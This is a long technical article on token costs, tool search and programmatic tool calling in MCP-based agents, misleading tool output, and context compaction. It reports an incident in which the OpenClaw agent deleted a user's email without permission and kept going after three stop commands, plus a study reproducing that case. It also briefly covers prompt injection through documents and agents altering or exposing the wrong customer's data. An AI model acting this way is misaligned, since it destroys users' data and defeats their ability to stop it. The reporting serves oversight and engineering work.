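Published figures for the catalogue's size range from about 4,000 to 55,000 tokens. The lowest is from Sumi's *The MCP tax* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives another. Two other sources are from companies that sell ways to avoid this token overhead. PolicyLayer's *The GitHub MCP server costs 14,406 tokens before the first call* lists the size of every tool, and Unblocked's *The 55,000-Token Problem With the GitHub MCP Server (and 4 Fixes)* collects counts by several bloggers.

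| Date | Source | Tools | Tokens | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic | 35 | about 26,000 | 743 |
| 2026 | Unblocked, highest count | 93 | about 55,000 | 591 |
| 5 June 2026 | PolicyLayer | 86 | 14,406 | 168 |
| 9 August 2026 | Sumi | 26 | about 3,960 | 152 |

The number of tools explains only part of this range, because the tokens per tool also vary, from 168 to 743. PolicyLayer counted only names, descriptions and argument schemas, and it used OpenAI's tokenizer, which differs from Anthropic's. GitHub also rewrote many of the tools between these dates. At 168 to 743 tokens per tool, the default set of about 40 takes between 7,000 and 30,000 tokens.

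Sumi probably measured a different server. The article describes the GitHub server on its list as archived, or no longer maintained. PolicyLayer's *The Server Github MCP server costs 3,553 tokens before the first call* also has a separate entry for a server with the same number of tools. Unblocked also counts 26 tools, at 4,200 tokens, and presents them as GitHub's current default. That count may come from the archived server too, since the current default is larger.

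### Searching the catalogue

Suppose an agent is connected to GitHub and several other services and has to open a pull request. Tool search works like this:

1. The scaffolding fetches the full catalogue from each server but doesn't show it to the model. The model gets a search tool and, in some scaffoldings, a list of tool names.
2. The model calls the search tool with a query such as "create pull request".
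3. The search program compares the query with the names and descriptions in the catalogue and picks the best matches.
4. The scaffolding adds the full descriptions of those tools to the end of the conversation.
5. The model calls the tool it wants in the usual way.

In Anthropic's example, an agent with more than 50 tools starts with about 77,000 tokens in its context window. With tool search, it uses about 8,700, including the three to five descriptions it loads. In internal tests, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 percent and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks.

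In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a public benchmark, with 36 MCP servers connected. Tool search reduced total tokens by 47 percent without changing accuracy. Newer models may gain less accuracy from tool search because they are better at choosing from a long list, but the two companies used different tests. An agent with only one or two servers would save fewer tokens than OpenAI's. Cost probably falls by less than 47 percent, because an unchanging catalogue is mostly read from the cache at a reduced price.

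Both companies sell the models they tested, but a user's measurement confirms a large effect on the first request. In *Tool search hid 40,170 tokens from our first request*, the blogger rulestack describes running Claude Code with 88 MCP tools in September 2026. The first request had 20,819 tokens with tool search and 60,989 without it.

Claude Code also has a setting that uses tool search only if the descriptions would fill a chosen percentage of the context window. When rulestack set this to 5 percent, Claude Code loaded all 88 descriptions, because the model's million-token window put the threshold at 50,000 tokens. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends a threshold of 1 to 5 percent, but even 1 percent of a window this large allows 10,000 tokens of descriptions in every request.

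### Missed tools and extra turns

A search can miss the right tool if its name or description is vague. Anthropic gives the example of `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query". An agent searching for a customer's purchases might not find it and could conclude that no such tool exists. It might then use an unsuitable tool, as the ServiceNow agent did when it created a support ticket because it had no tool for ordering an iPad. Listing tool names in the prompt reduces this risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported how often searches missed the right tool.

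Morrow warns that if developers improve one description at a time, a tool may attract requests it can't handle, so they should test descriptions together. Agents at Amazon's Prime Video, which open categories of tools on demand, had trouble picking a tool when definitions overlapped or there were too many categories, according to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project for AI agent software.

Each search also takes a turn, which becomes expensive late in a session. In the 200-turn example from the first section, a search at turn 150 resends about 225,000 tokens, 15 times the size of the 15,000-token catalogue. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded from the start.

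Unloading descriptions in the middle of a session can cost more than it saves, because it invalidates the prompt cache. In the same example, removing the catalogue at turn 150 would cost the equivalent of 256,000 extra full-price tokens at Anthropic's standard rates and save only 75,000 over the remaining 50 turns. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by appending the descriptions that a search finds to the end of the context. A scaffold can also give the model one permanent tool that takes the name and arguments of any other tool, so the tool list never changes.

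### Copying a document with direct calls and with code

Tool search does nothing about long tool results. In an example that Anthropic published in November 2025, an agent has to copy the written record of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive to Salesforce, where companies keep customer data. With direct calls, the document passes through the model twice:

1. The model calls the Drive tool, and the whole document, about 25,000 tokens, enters the context window.
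2. The model calls the Salesforce tool and writes out the whole document again as one of the arguments.
3. Salesforce confirms the change. Both copies stay in the session, and the scaffolding resends them with every later turn.

The second copy is output, which costs more than input. The model may also change or omit something as it copies. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a short program instead, roughly like this:

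```
doc = drive.get_document(id="abc123")
salesforce.update_record(id="00Q5", notes=doc.content)
print("Meeting record saved")
```

The scaffolding has already turned each tool description into a function the program can call. It runs the program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. When the program reaches the first line, the sandbox passes the call to the scaffolding, which contacts the Drive server and returns the document to the program. The second line sends the document to Salesforce in the same way. The model receives only the printed message.

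A program can also replace many turns. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent must find which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. With direct calls, it requests each person's expenses separately, reads more than 2,000 items and adds them up itself. A program can fetch the expenses, add them up and return only the names and totals of the people who overspent.

### How much code saves

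Anthropic's November 2025 post is best known for reporting a fall in token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or 98.7 percent. The figure comes from an engineering illustration, not a controlled experiment. Anthropic doesn't name a model, a set of tasks or a success rate, and Willison (2025) pointed out in *Code execution with MCP* that the company released no code for the system. The figure is also weak evidence of the benefit of keeping documents out of the context window, because the agent in the illustration saves tokens by reading only the tool descriptions it needs from files in a folder. Tool search could save about as much, and the Model Context Protocol guidance uses the same two numbers to explain tool search.

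Later that month, Anthropic released programmatic tool calling as a product and reported a smaller reduction in token use. On complex research tasks, average use fell 37 percent, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens. Accuracy rose from 25.6 to 28.5 percent on an internal test and from 46.5 to 51.2 percent on another benchmark. Anthropic says the method is less useful for single calls, short results and tasks where the model needs to think about all the data.

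Cloudflare, which hosts websites and programs, calls its version Code Mode. The model writes a program in TypeScript, a common web programming language, and Cloudflare runs it in a sandbox that blocks ordinary internet access. The program can reach only the MCP servers the developer has connected.

Port of Context, which sells a similar product, tested it in a case study published by AAIF. AAIF maintains goose, the scaffolding used in the test. Agents had to search GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News for recent mentions of "code mode" and post a summary to the chat service Slack. Three models each did the task three times with code and three times with direct calls.

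| | Code | Direct calls |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries delivered | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Average input tokens | 31,800 | 93,600 |
| Average cost | $0.20 | $0.41 |

The runs with direct calls failed because they exceeded a limit on tokens per minute. The four searches returned more than 100,000 tokens in total, all of which entered the context window. On an account with a higher limit, these runs might have delivered every summary, so the trial is better evidence about token use than about reliability.

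At least five of the nine summaries written with code gave a wrong total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for the words "code" and "mode" separately, which matched about 25,000 GitHub issues, and in one run it reported 208,107 mentions. GPT-5.4 searched for the right phrase, but in two runs its program counted the results returned, which the server capped at 50 per search, instead of reading the total. One summary therefore reported 122 mentions when there were about 4,640.

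Not every model benefits from calling tools in a program. Mak and colleagues found that it helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.5.

### Running the program safely

A program written by a model can contain mistakes or follow malicious instructions that the model found in a document. Model Context Protocol guidance therefore recommends running it in a sandbox with no direct network access and limits on time and memory. The scaffolding keeps passwords and access tokens and adds them to each call, so the program never has access to them. Developers have to set up and maintain all this, unless they pay a provider to do it.

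A sandboxed program can still do harm through its tools. If it can read private files with one tool and post messages with another, it can leak the files without any other network access. Under the guidance, scaffoldings should therefore check every tool call the program makes, even if the user has approved the program as a whole. To avoid dozens of approval prompts, the user can approve one type of action, such as creating tickets, for the whole run.

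A program can also stop halfway. If it fails while creating the seventh of ten tickets, the first six already exist, and rerunning it may duplicate them. The model has to check what the program did before rerunning it. Anthropic recommends programmatic calling particularly for operations that are safe to repeat.

### Data missing from the transcript

With programmatic calling, the transcript contains only the program and its output, not every result the tools return, as it would with direct calls. In the Drive example, a reviewer can see that the agent copied document `abc123`, but not what the document contained. In the travel budget example, the reviewer can see who overspent but can't check the totals against the expense items.

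Anthropic presents this as a privacy advantage, since customers' addresses can move from a spreadsheet to Salesforce without passing through the model. But it can also hide mistakes from both the model and the reviewer. GPT-5.4's total of 122 mentions looks plausible on its own, and to find the error someone would have to read the program closely or look at the original search results.

This affects web search as well as business data. Claude has written code to filter pages during web searches since February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*. Claude then reads only what the filter kept, so a reviewer needs the unfiltered pages to find out what it missed.

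A reviewer therefore needs logs from the place where the code ran. In Anthropic's version, the developer's software receives each tool call separately, with its arguments and a `caller` field that identifies the program, so the developer can store the calls and their results. Port of Context's version returns the program's output and any errors to the agent, but the search results stay in the sandbox.

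Shell agents leave a similar gap when they pipe data from one command to another. This gap can be harder to fill because a shell command with its own credentials can contact a service directly. If a sandbox can reach the outside only through the scaffolding, the scaffolding can log every call.

### Scaffoldings in late 2026

Claude Code now uses tool search by default. On 9 August 2026, Sumi found that connecting an MCP server with 14 tools did not measurably change the size of Claude Code's first request. But Claude Code sends every tool description if the developer connects it to a host other than Anthropic's, because many other hosts don't support tool search.

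This may explain why Alier Forment and colleagues counted Claude Code among the scaffoldings that send every description. At least one of their Claude Code runs used GLM-5.2, which isn't an Anthropic model. They also counted Codex, although *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) had described its tool search in March. Codex's behaviour may depend on the model and settings. In OpenAI's API, tool search works only with GPT-5.4 and later models, and developers have to switch it on.

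Other scaffoldings were slower to change. In June 2026, PolicyLayer listed Cursor, Windsurf and Gemini CLI as loading all tool descriptions at the start, while Microsoft's VS Code had an experimental way of grouping tools.

With tool search, MCP can use about as many tokens as the command line. Checkly's *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?* compared the MCP server and command line of Playwright, a program that controls web browsers. Claude Code had to add a product to a shopping cart, three times with each interface. The sessions ended with 48,000 to 50,000 tokens in the context window with MCP and 45,000 to 48,000 with the command line. Playwright's MCP server had also stopped returning a full description of the page after every click, and now saves it to a file that the agent can read if necessary.

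### The July 2026 revision of MCP

*MCPはなぜ復権したのか* ("Why has MCP made a comeback?"; Hiraoku, 2026) distinguishes problems with the protocol from problems with the software that uses it. MCP never required scaffoldings to show the model every tool description, so they could add tool search without a new version of the protocol. The 28 July 2026 revision mainly dealt with a different problem, the difficulty of running MCP servers for many users.

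The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions and the opening exchange of messages between a scaffolding and a server. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so any copy of the server can respond. In the previous version, the server could start a session after the opening exchange, and later requests then had to reach the same machine or one with access to the same session data.

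The revision also makes catalogues easier to cache. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the tool list no longer varies between connections, and each list includes a limit on how long the scaffolding can reuse it. If the server also keeps its tools in a fixed order, a scaffolding that sends the full catalogue can reconnect without changing the start of its prompt.

Several other changes help people supervise agents. Requests sent over the web now have the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can log or block calls to a tool such as `delete_file` without reading the rest of the request. Servers must reject a request if the header and the contents don't match. A server can also respond to a call by requesting confirmation, for instance before deleting three files. The scaffolding then gets the user's answer and resends the call with it attached.

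The new version also standardises the labels that connect log entries from different systems, so a developer can follow one tool call from the scaffolding to the MCP server and on to any service the server contacts (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The linked entries can show a reviewer which calls a program made and in what order, but they include the documents it handled only if the developer logs them.

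## A search tool that returned 20 of 4,772 documents without saying so

A tool's result can mislead an agent even when all of it enters the transcript. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a digitised archive of 17,807 documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When the agent looked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)" above the list, although the archive had 4,772 matches. The tool never fetched more than 20 documents at a time, but this limit appeared only in its code, which the agent couldn't see. Ninety years in the archive each had more than 20 matching documents.

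The fault was in the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. The search worked as its developers intended.

### Four kinds of omission

The 1920 search did not report how complete its list was. Another tool did not report how much of the material it had searched. It looked for a word within one document but read only the first million characters of each field. If it found nothing, it still printed "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had transcripts longer than the limit, and in seven of them at least one word appeared only beyond it, in one case starting 72 characters past the limit.

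An early draft of the tool's formatter also presented estimated page numbers as actual ones. The tool estimated the page of each match from its position in the text, so it would place a word halfway through a 14-page document on page 8. The developers caught the mislabeling in code review, and Jeffries recreated it for an experiment.

The fourth omission was that the tools printed identifiers without stating whether they were document numbers or page scan numbers. The archive numbers documents and scans separately, and all but two of the document numbers are also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. In one production incident, the agent cited a document number as a scan number, which produced a valid-looking reference to the wrong item. A request with the wrong kind of number succeeds, so the agent gets no error message.

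### The same result in two wordings

Jeffries tested how much the wording matters with 40 tool results, ten for each kind of omission. Each had a version with the omission and a repaired version. For the 1920 search, they began like this:

```
Found 20 document(s) from 1920-1920:
Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents with dates in 1920-1920
```

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question about every version five times, making 1,200 runs. Jeffries had listed in advance which claims the evidence could not support. Two models graded the answers against these lists, agreeing on 96 percent, and a human settled the rest. The table covers the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to refine the grading, and each percentage is based on 120 answers.

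| Missing information | Answers with an unsupported claim, original wording | Answers with an unsupported claim, repaired wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 100% | 20% |
| Origin of an identifier | 100% | 94% |

The 62 percent for completeness probably understates the problem. The grading rules forbade claiming that the archive had 20 documents from 1920 but allowed saying that the search had found 20. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers passed on this basis, although a user would probably assume that 20 was the total.

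Some of the remaining errors about uncertainty came from a second page number on the same line. The repaired text marked page 8 as an estimate, but it also gave the page's number within the archive, 149. Agents sometimes treated 149 as certain, although it depended on the same estimate.

The repaired wording contained instructions as well as facts, so the experiment doesn't show what the facts alone would have achieved. The problem is clearest for scope. In the example that Jeffries prints, the original output included permission to tell the user that the word does not appear in the transcript, so agents that made this false claim were doing what the tool's text allowed. The repaired output included an instruction not to make the claim.

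The repair for identifiers was much smaller. In the printed example, it changed `[1064]` to `[doc:1064]` without explanation. The user wanted a scan number, which the output didn't contain, and only 7 of the 120 answers to the repaired version mentioned this. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the difference between the two kinds of number. The scan tool could, for example, accept only identifiers that begin with `scan:`. Stating in the output that it contained no scan number might also have helped, but the experiment tested neither remedy.

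Jeffries chose cases with known defects, so the percentages don't show how often the assistant misleads its users. The agents in the experiment saw only one tool result, couldn't search further, and lacked the production system's standing instructions, which warn about some of these defects.

### Why automated checkers accepted the errors

Some systems have a second model check an agent's answer against the tool output. Jeffries gave three such checkers false answers, such as that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920, with both the original and the repaired wording of the output. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the checkers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the original wording and rejected it all 90 times with the repaired wording. For identifiers, they still accepted it 14 of 30 times with the repaired wording, down from 18 of 30.

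A checker that reads only tool output can catch an answer that contradicts the output, but it can't catch an error in the output itself, such as a fact that the formatter left out. A model from another company has the same problem because it reads the same text. When checkers judged false answers about scope, completeness and uncertainty from other companies' models, they accepted 92 to 95 percent of them. A person who reviews only the transcript can't detect errors in the output either.

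In a control, Jeffries varied both the evidence and the question for 46 false answers about scope and completeness. The table shows how often the checkers accepted these answers.

| Question to the checker | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

The checkers rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked to judge whether the answer was correct. A checker asked only whether the output supports an answer can reasonably ignore other facts. A reliable check therefore needs a source that doesn't pass through the formatter, such as a count directly from the database. Jeffries supplied the relevant facts in this test, but a checker in normal use would have to know what to look up.

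### Disclosure without instructions

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested disclosures that came without instructions. In one of their 16 tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking, averaged over the tasks. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

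| What the agent received | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match, limit stated in the tool description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Including the total number of matches in the result was enough to change what the newest models did. Without the total, they acted almost as often as when there really was only one match, so a better model doesn't remove the need to report it. Most earlier models acted even when they had the total.

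An exact total is also more useful than a general warning. With the note, the newest models rarely acted even when only one reservation existed, because the note was the same whether there was one or two. With a total, an agent can proceed if there is one match and investigate if there are two.

Listing every match can expose private information. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned only the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations. Returning both customers made these wrong changes rarer, but agents still revealed the other customer's details in at least 30 percent of conversations. The researchers then had the lookup ask for a street and return an account only if the street matched. This prevented both harms for truthful users who knew their street,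 and agents completed as many tasks as when there was only one such customer.

### Similar omissions in other tools

Zhao and colleagues also had a model examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among tools that limit their results, about two in five of those from MCP servers and agent toolkits gave no sign that more records existed. MCP's June 2025 version had no standard field for marking a tool result as partial.

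Scientific tools have the same weakness. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 cases in 15 biological databases and similar resources where a call appeared to succeed but information or functions were missing. They tested suspected failures, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are. Their agent generally reported obvious problems, such as an unavailable service, but often failed to mention that a list might be incomplete.

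An empty result can also mislead. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The search found 28,417 people with the database's own term, `vp`, and none with `vice_president`. When the range was written as `51-200` instead of `51,200`, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size limit. Every request returned a success status.

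In full runs with 12 models, agents noticed such failures in 12 percent of cases. In 41 percent, they wrongly told the user that nothing matched. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's schema reduced the use of wrong terms from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company through which they reached the databases.

Developers can look for these omissions in their own code. Jeffries wrote a prompt that has a coding agent compare each tool result's text with what the code does. In an old version of the archive's software, the agent found both defects still present and twelve others, though Jeffries knew the original defects when writing the prompt. The agent also found that a tool in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, reported messages as not found if they were older than the history it had searched. OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted a fix.

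### A simulation report saved to a file

Accurate output can also lead to a wrong answer, depending on how it reaches the agent. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that required PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. In one condition, the scaffolding pasted the simulator's report into the session, shortening it if it exceeded 100,000 characters. In another, it saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents so it could read the sections it needed.

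An agent can also have PHREEQC write chosen values to a second file with more digits. In one task, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750. When the report was in a file, the three GPT models did not open it in 42 to 60 percent of runs, compared with about 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

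PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls. The reruns showed whether an agent had computed the right value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had chosen it. These are the results for GPT-5.2. The last three columns cover only the 137 questions with numeric answers.

| Delivery | Accuracy | Report unread | Computed the right value | Saw it, if computed | Chose it, if seen |
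|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the session | 67.7% | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Saved to a file | 58.0% | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| File, with instruction to round | 59.5% | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
| File, with instruction to use the report | 66.8% | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

The model computed the right value about as often with either form of delivery. It lost accuracy mainly at the last step, when it had seen the value but chose another answer. To rule out differences between simulations, Zhang and colleagues also stopped GPT-5.2's runs after the first successful simulation and continued each run once with each form of delivery. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower with the file.

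Telling the agent to round correctly didn't help. Telling it that the report was authoritative made it read the report, and it then nearly always chose the right value when it saw that value. The gain in overall accuracy is less certain for GPT-5.2, because a new run without the instruction scored 63.3 percent, only 3.5 points below the score with it. GPT-5.4 gained about eight points. Pasting in every report that fitted within the limit, and using a file only for longer ones, also largely solved the problem.

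The size of the loss depends on the test, because the answer options often differed only in the last digit. Outside such a test, 2.75065 would be a good answer. But sometimes the agent's own file contained a different quantity from the one in the question, a mistake that would matter in any setting. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models in the comparison showed no clear loss of accuracy from file delivery.

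### What short output still has to include

Shorter tool output saves tokens on every later turn, but a careless cut can do more harm than good. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of a computer's activity. The agent's scaffolding cut long results at a fixed number of characters. This damaged 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6 percent of the context window. In the cut results, a field near the beginning reached the model 99.3 percent of the time, and one near the end only 4.7 percent.

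In a controlled test, the agent found the fault in all 15 runs with these cuts, compared with 14 of 15 when the scaffolding removed only whole records. But its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, and to 76 when the fields came in reverse order. Input tokens rose by 5 and 14 percent, respectively. These faults left several clues, so the agent could find the answer another way. It is still uncertain whether the cuts also cause wrong diagnoses when the only clue is in a lost field.

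*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports a similar effect in Claude Code. The most aggressive compression tested removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool output but raised the bill by 6.8 percent. Compression can lead the agent to retrieve more information or take more turns, and most of the input cost came from cached text anyway.

A notice about missing results uses very few tokens by comparison. The part of the repaired 1920 notice that Jeffries prints is about 130 characters, or roughly 30 tokens, longer than the original.

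A fixed-length cut removes the end of a long result, including any truncation notice placed there, so the scaffolding should add the notice after cutting. *Stratum* (2026) describes one design, in which every tool response includes the page number, the number of pages and whether more content exists.

Agents may not request the next page even when they can. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no such requests after oversized results in the logs of one MCP service, but could not confirm this elsewhere. A notice can therefore also suggest a narrower search, as SWE-agent's search commands do and as Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends for shortened results.

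Anthropic also describes a Slack tool that can return a short response of 72 tokens or a detailed one of 206. The short response omits the identifiers that the agent needs to fetch replies, but the agent can request the detailed version. Both versions need to include totals, units and the distinction between estimates and measured values, because an agent with no sign that these are missing has no reason to request them. They also need to be kept when old output is later removed. A summary that keeps the 20 documents from 1920 but drops the total of 4,772 would recreate the original error.

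## Keeping, deleting or summarising old tool output in a long session

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that the OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox without permission. She had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She said this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Compaction replaces older text with a summary, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

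Yue also posted screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, of OpenClaw running shell commands to clear out the inbox. One command had the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and an exception for a list of emails to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended its processes. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails.

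The screenshots show the commands and the ignored messages, but the role of compaction is Yue's inference. Checking it would require the summary that replaced her instruction, and these accounts don't include that summary. Yue had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed one. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did. This is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question reminded the agent of the instruction. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop.

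### Re-creating the inbox case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox task and instructed it not to act until told to. When the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the scaffolding compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

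The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37 percent). It did so in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8 percent). One summary also described the task as deleting promotional email and spam, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

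Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the agent didn't always follow the instruction even when it was in view. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, but not how often a stronger model would make the same mistake. It also can't rule out that the "continue" message caused some of the deletions, because no group received that message with the full history.

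### How old tool output causes errors

Compaction is necessary because tool output fills the context window. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary tests, tool output made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a bug-fixing scaffold.

Long output can also make relevant text harder to find. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer questions from Booking.com data on flights, hotels and car rentals, such as what a car's cleanliness rating was or which price in a list was lowest. As the tool response grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 69 to 64 percent for GPT-4o, from 74 to 35 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and from 72 to 6 percent for Mistral Large.

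Other things changed along with the length of the response. Some questions became harder in themselves, because finding the lowest price takes more comparisons in a longer list. The relevant record also stayed at the beginning, so it was farther from the question at the end. When Kate and colleagues moved the record later in an 80,000-token response, every model did better.

In another of their tests, the model needed a fact from early in a conversation to make a later tool call. With 80,000 tokens of conversation, Llama 3.1 70B made the right call 99 percent of the time if the user had stated the fact, but only 19 percent if it came from a tool result. Smaller models often showed the opposite pattern in shorter conversations, so facts from tool results are not always harder for models to use.

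A long history may also contain the agent's own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model made a mistake on turn 100. This happened even with large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect when the history had no errors.

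Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so the effect may now be smaller. But an agent's mistake can also change a file or database, and reasoning doesn't undo that.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, terminal tasks and biology, with models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and other families. In the software and terminal runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This may be because the agent could see the earlier mistake, because the mistake had left the files in a bad state, or because the agent had reached a hard part of the task.

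### Small error rates over many steps

If each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability p^n. This assumes that p stays constant and that mistakes are independent.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
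| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha and colleagues, ln(0.5)/ln(p). Reducing the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so an improvement that looks small on a single step can matter a lot over a long session.

Real agents differ from this model mainly because they can correct mistakes. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any lasting damage, the probability of success becomes:

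**(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n**

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step task. Repairing half its mistakes raises that to 61 percent, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90 percent. Making a tenth as many mistakes would have the same effect as repairing nine in ten.

However, agents often fail to recover from their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5 percent. Agents working on software often overlooked their errors but recovered because feedback, such as a failed test, revealed the errors. Agents working in a terminal more often noticed an error but couldn't fix it. A tool result that shows a problem and how to correct it can therefore be worth the space it takes up.

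Mistakes also tend to cluster, as the 11-to-14-fold increase shows. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs with no mistakes but more to repair in the rest.

METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. If such a task took 1,000 steps and an agent could not recover from mistakes, it would have to get each step right 99.93 percent of the time to reach that success rate. The tasks have checkable answers, so agents may be able to find and fix mistakes along the way.

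### Removing a mistake from the history

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing old mistakes from an agent's history helps prevent new ones, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one experiment, an agent had to fill in a plan, for example by choosing a meal for each day. The researchers stopped it at 319 points where it had already entered a wrong value, edited the history and had another model continue.

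The second model got 66 percent of the next few entries right when a note identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51 percent when the note was uninformative but the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the first agent entering the correct value, accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 50 percent for the unedited history. The plan still contained the wrong value in every case, but the rewritten history showed the entry as already correct, so the model had less reason to correct it.

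The note contained both the correct value and a statement that the plan was still wrong, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the note helped.

A second experiment used simulated everyday apps. The researchers varied whether a change to the apps' data had happened and whether the tool result reported success or failure. The table shows how often the two models completed the whole task.

| | Result reports failure | Result reports success |
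|---|---|---|
| Change did not happen | 45% | 28% |
| Change happened | 38% | 49% |

Models did better with the true report in both cases. Scaffolding can therefore safely remove a mistake that had no lasting effect, such as a rejected command. If the mistake changed something, the history should show what happened and whether the agent has fixed it. Compaction is a particular risk here, because a summary that lists a failed step as done would have the same effect as the false success report.

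### Four ways to shorten the history

Scaffoldings reduce tool output in four main ways:

| Method | What the model can no longer see | What can remain in the stored record |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating each result | The part that was cut, which it never saw | The shortened result, or the full one if the scaffolding saved it first |
| Hiding old results | Old tool output, but not its own calls and reasoning | All results, if the scaffolding edits only the copy it sends to the model |
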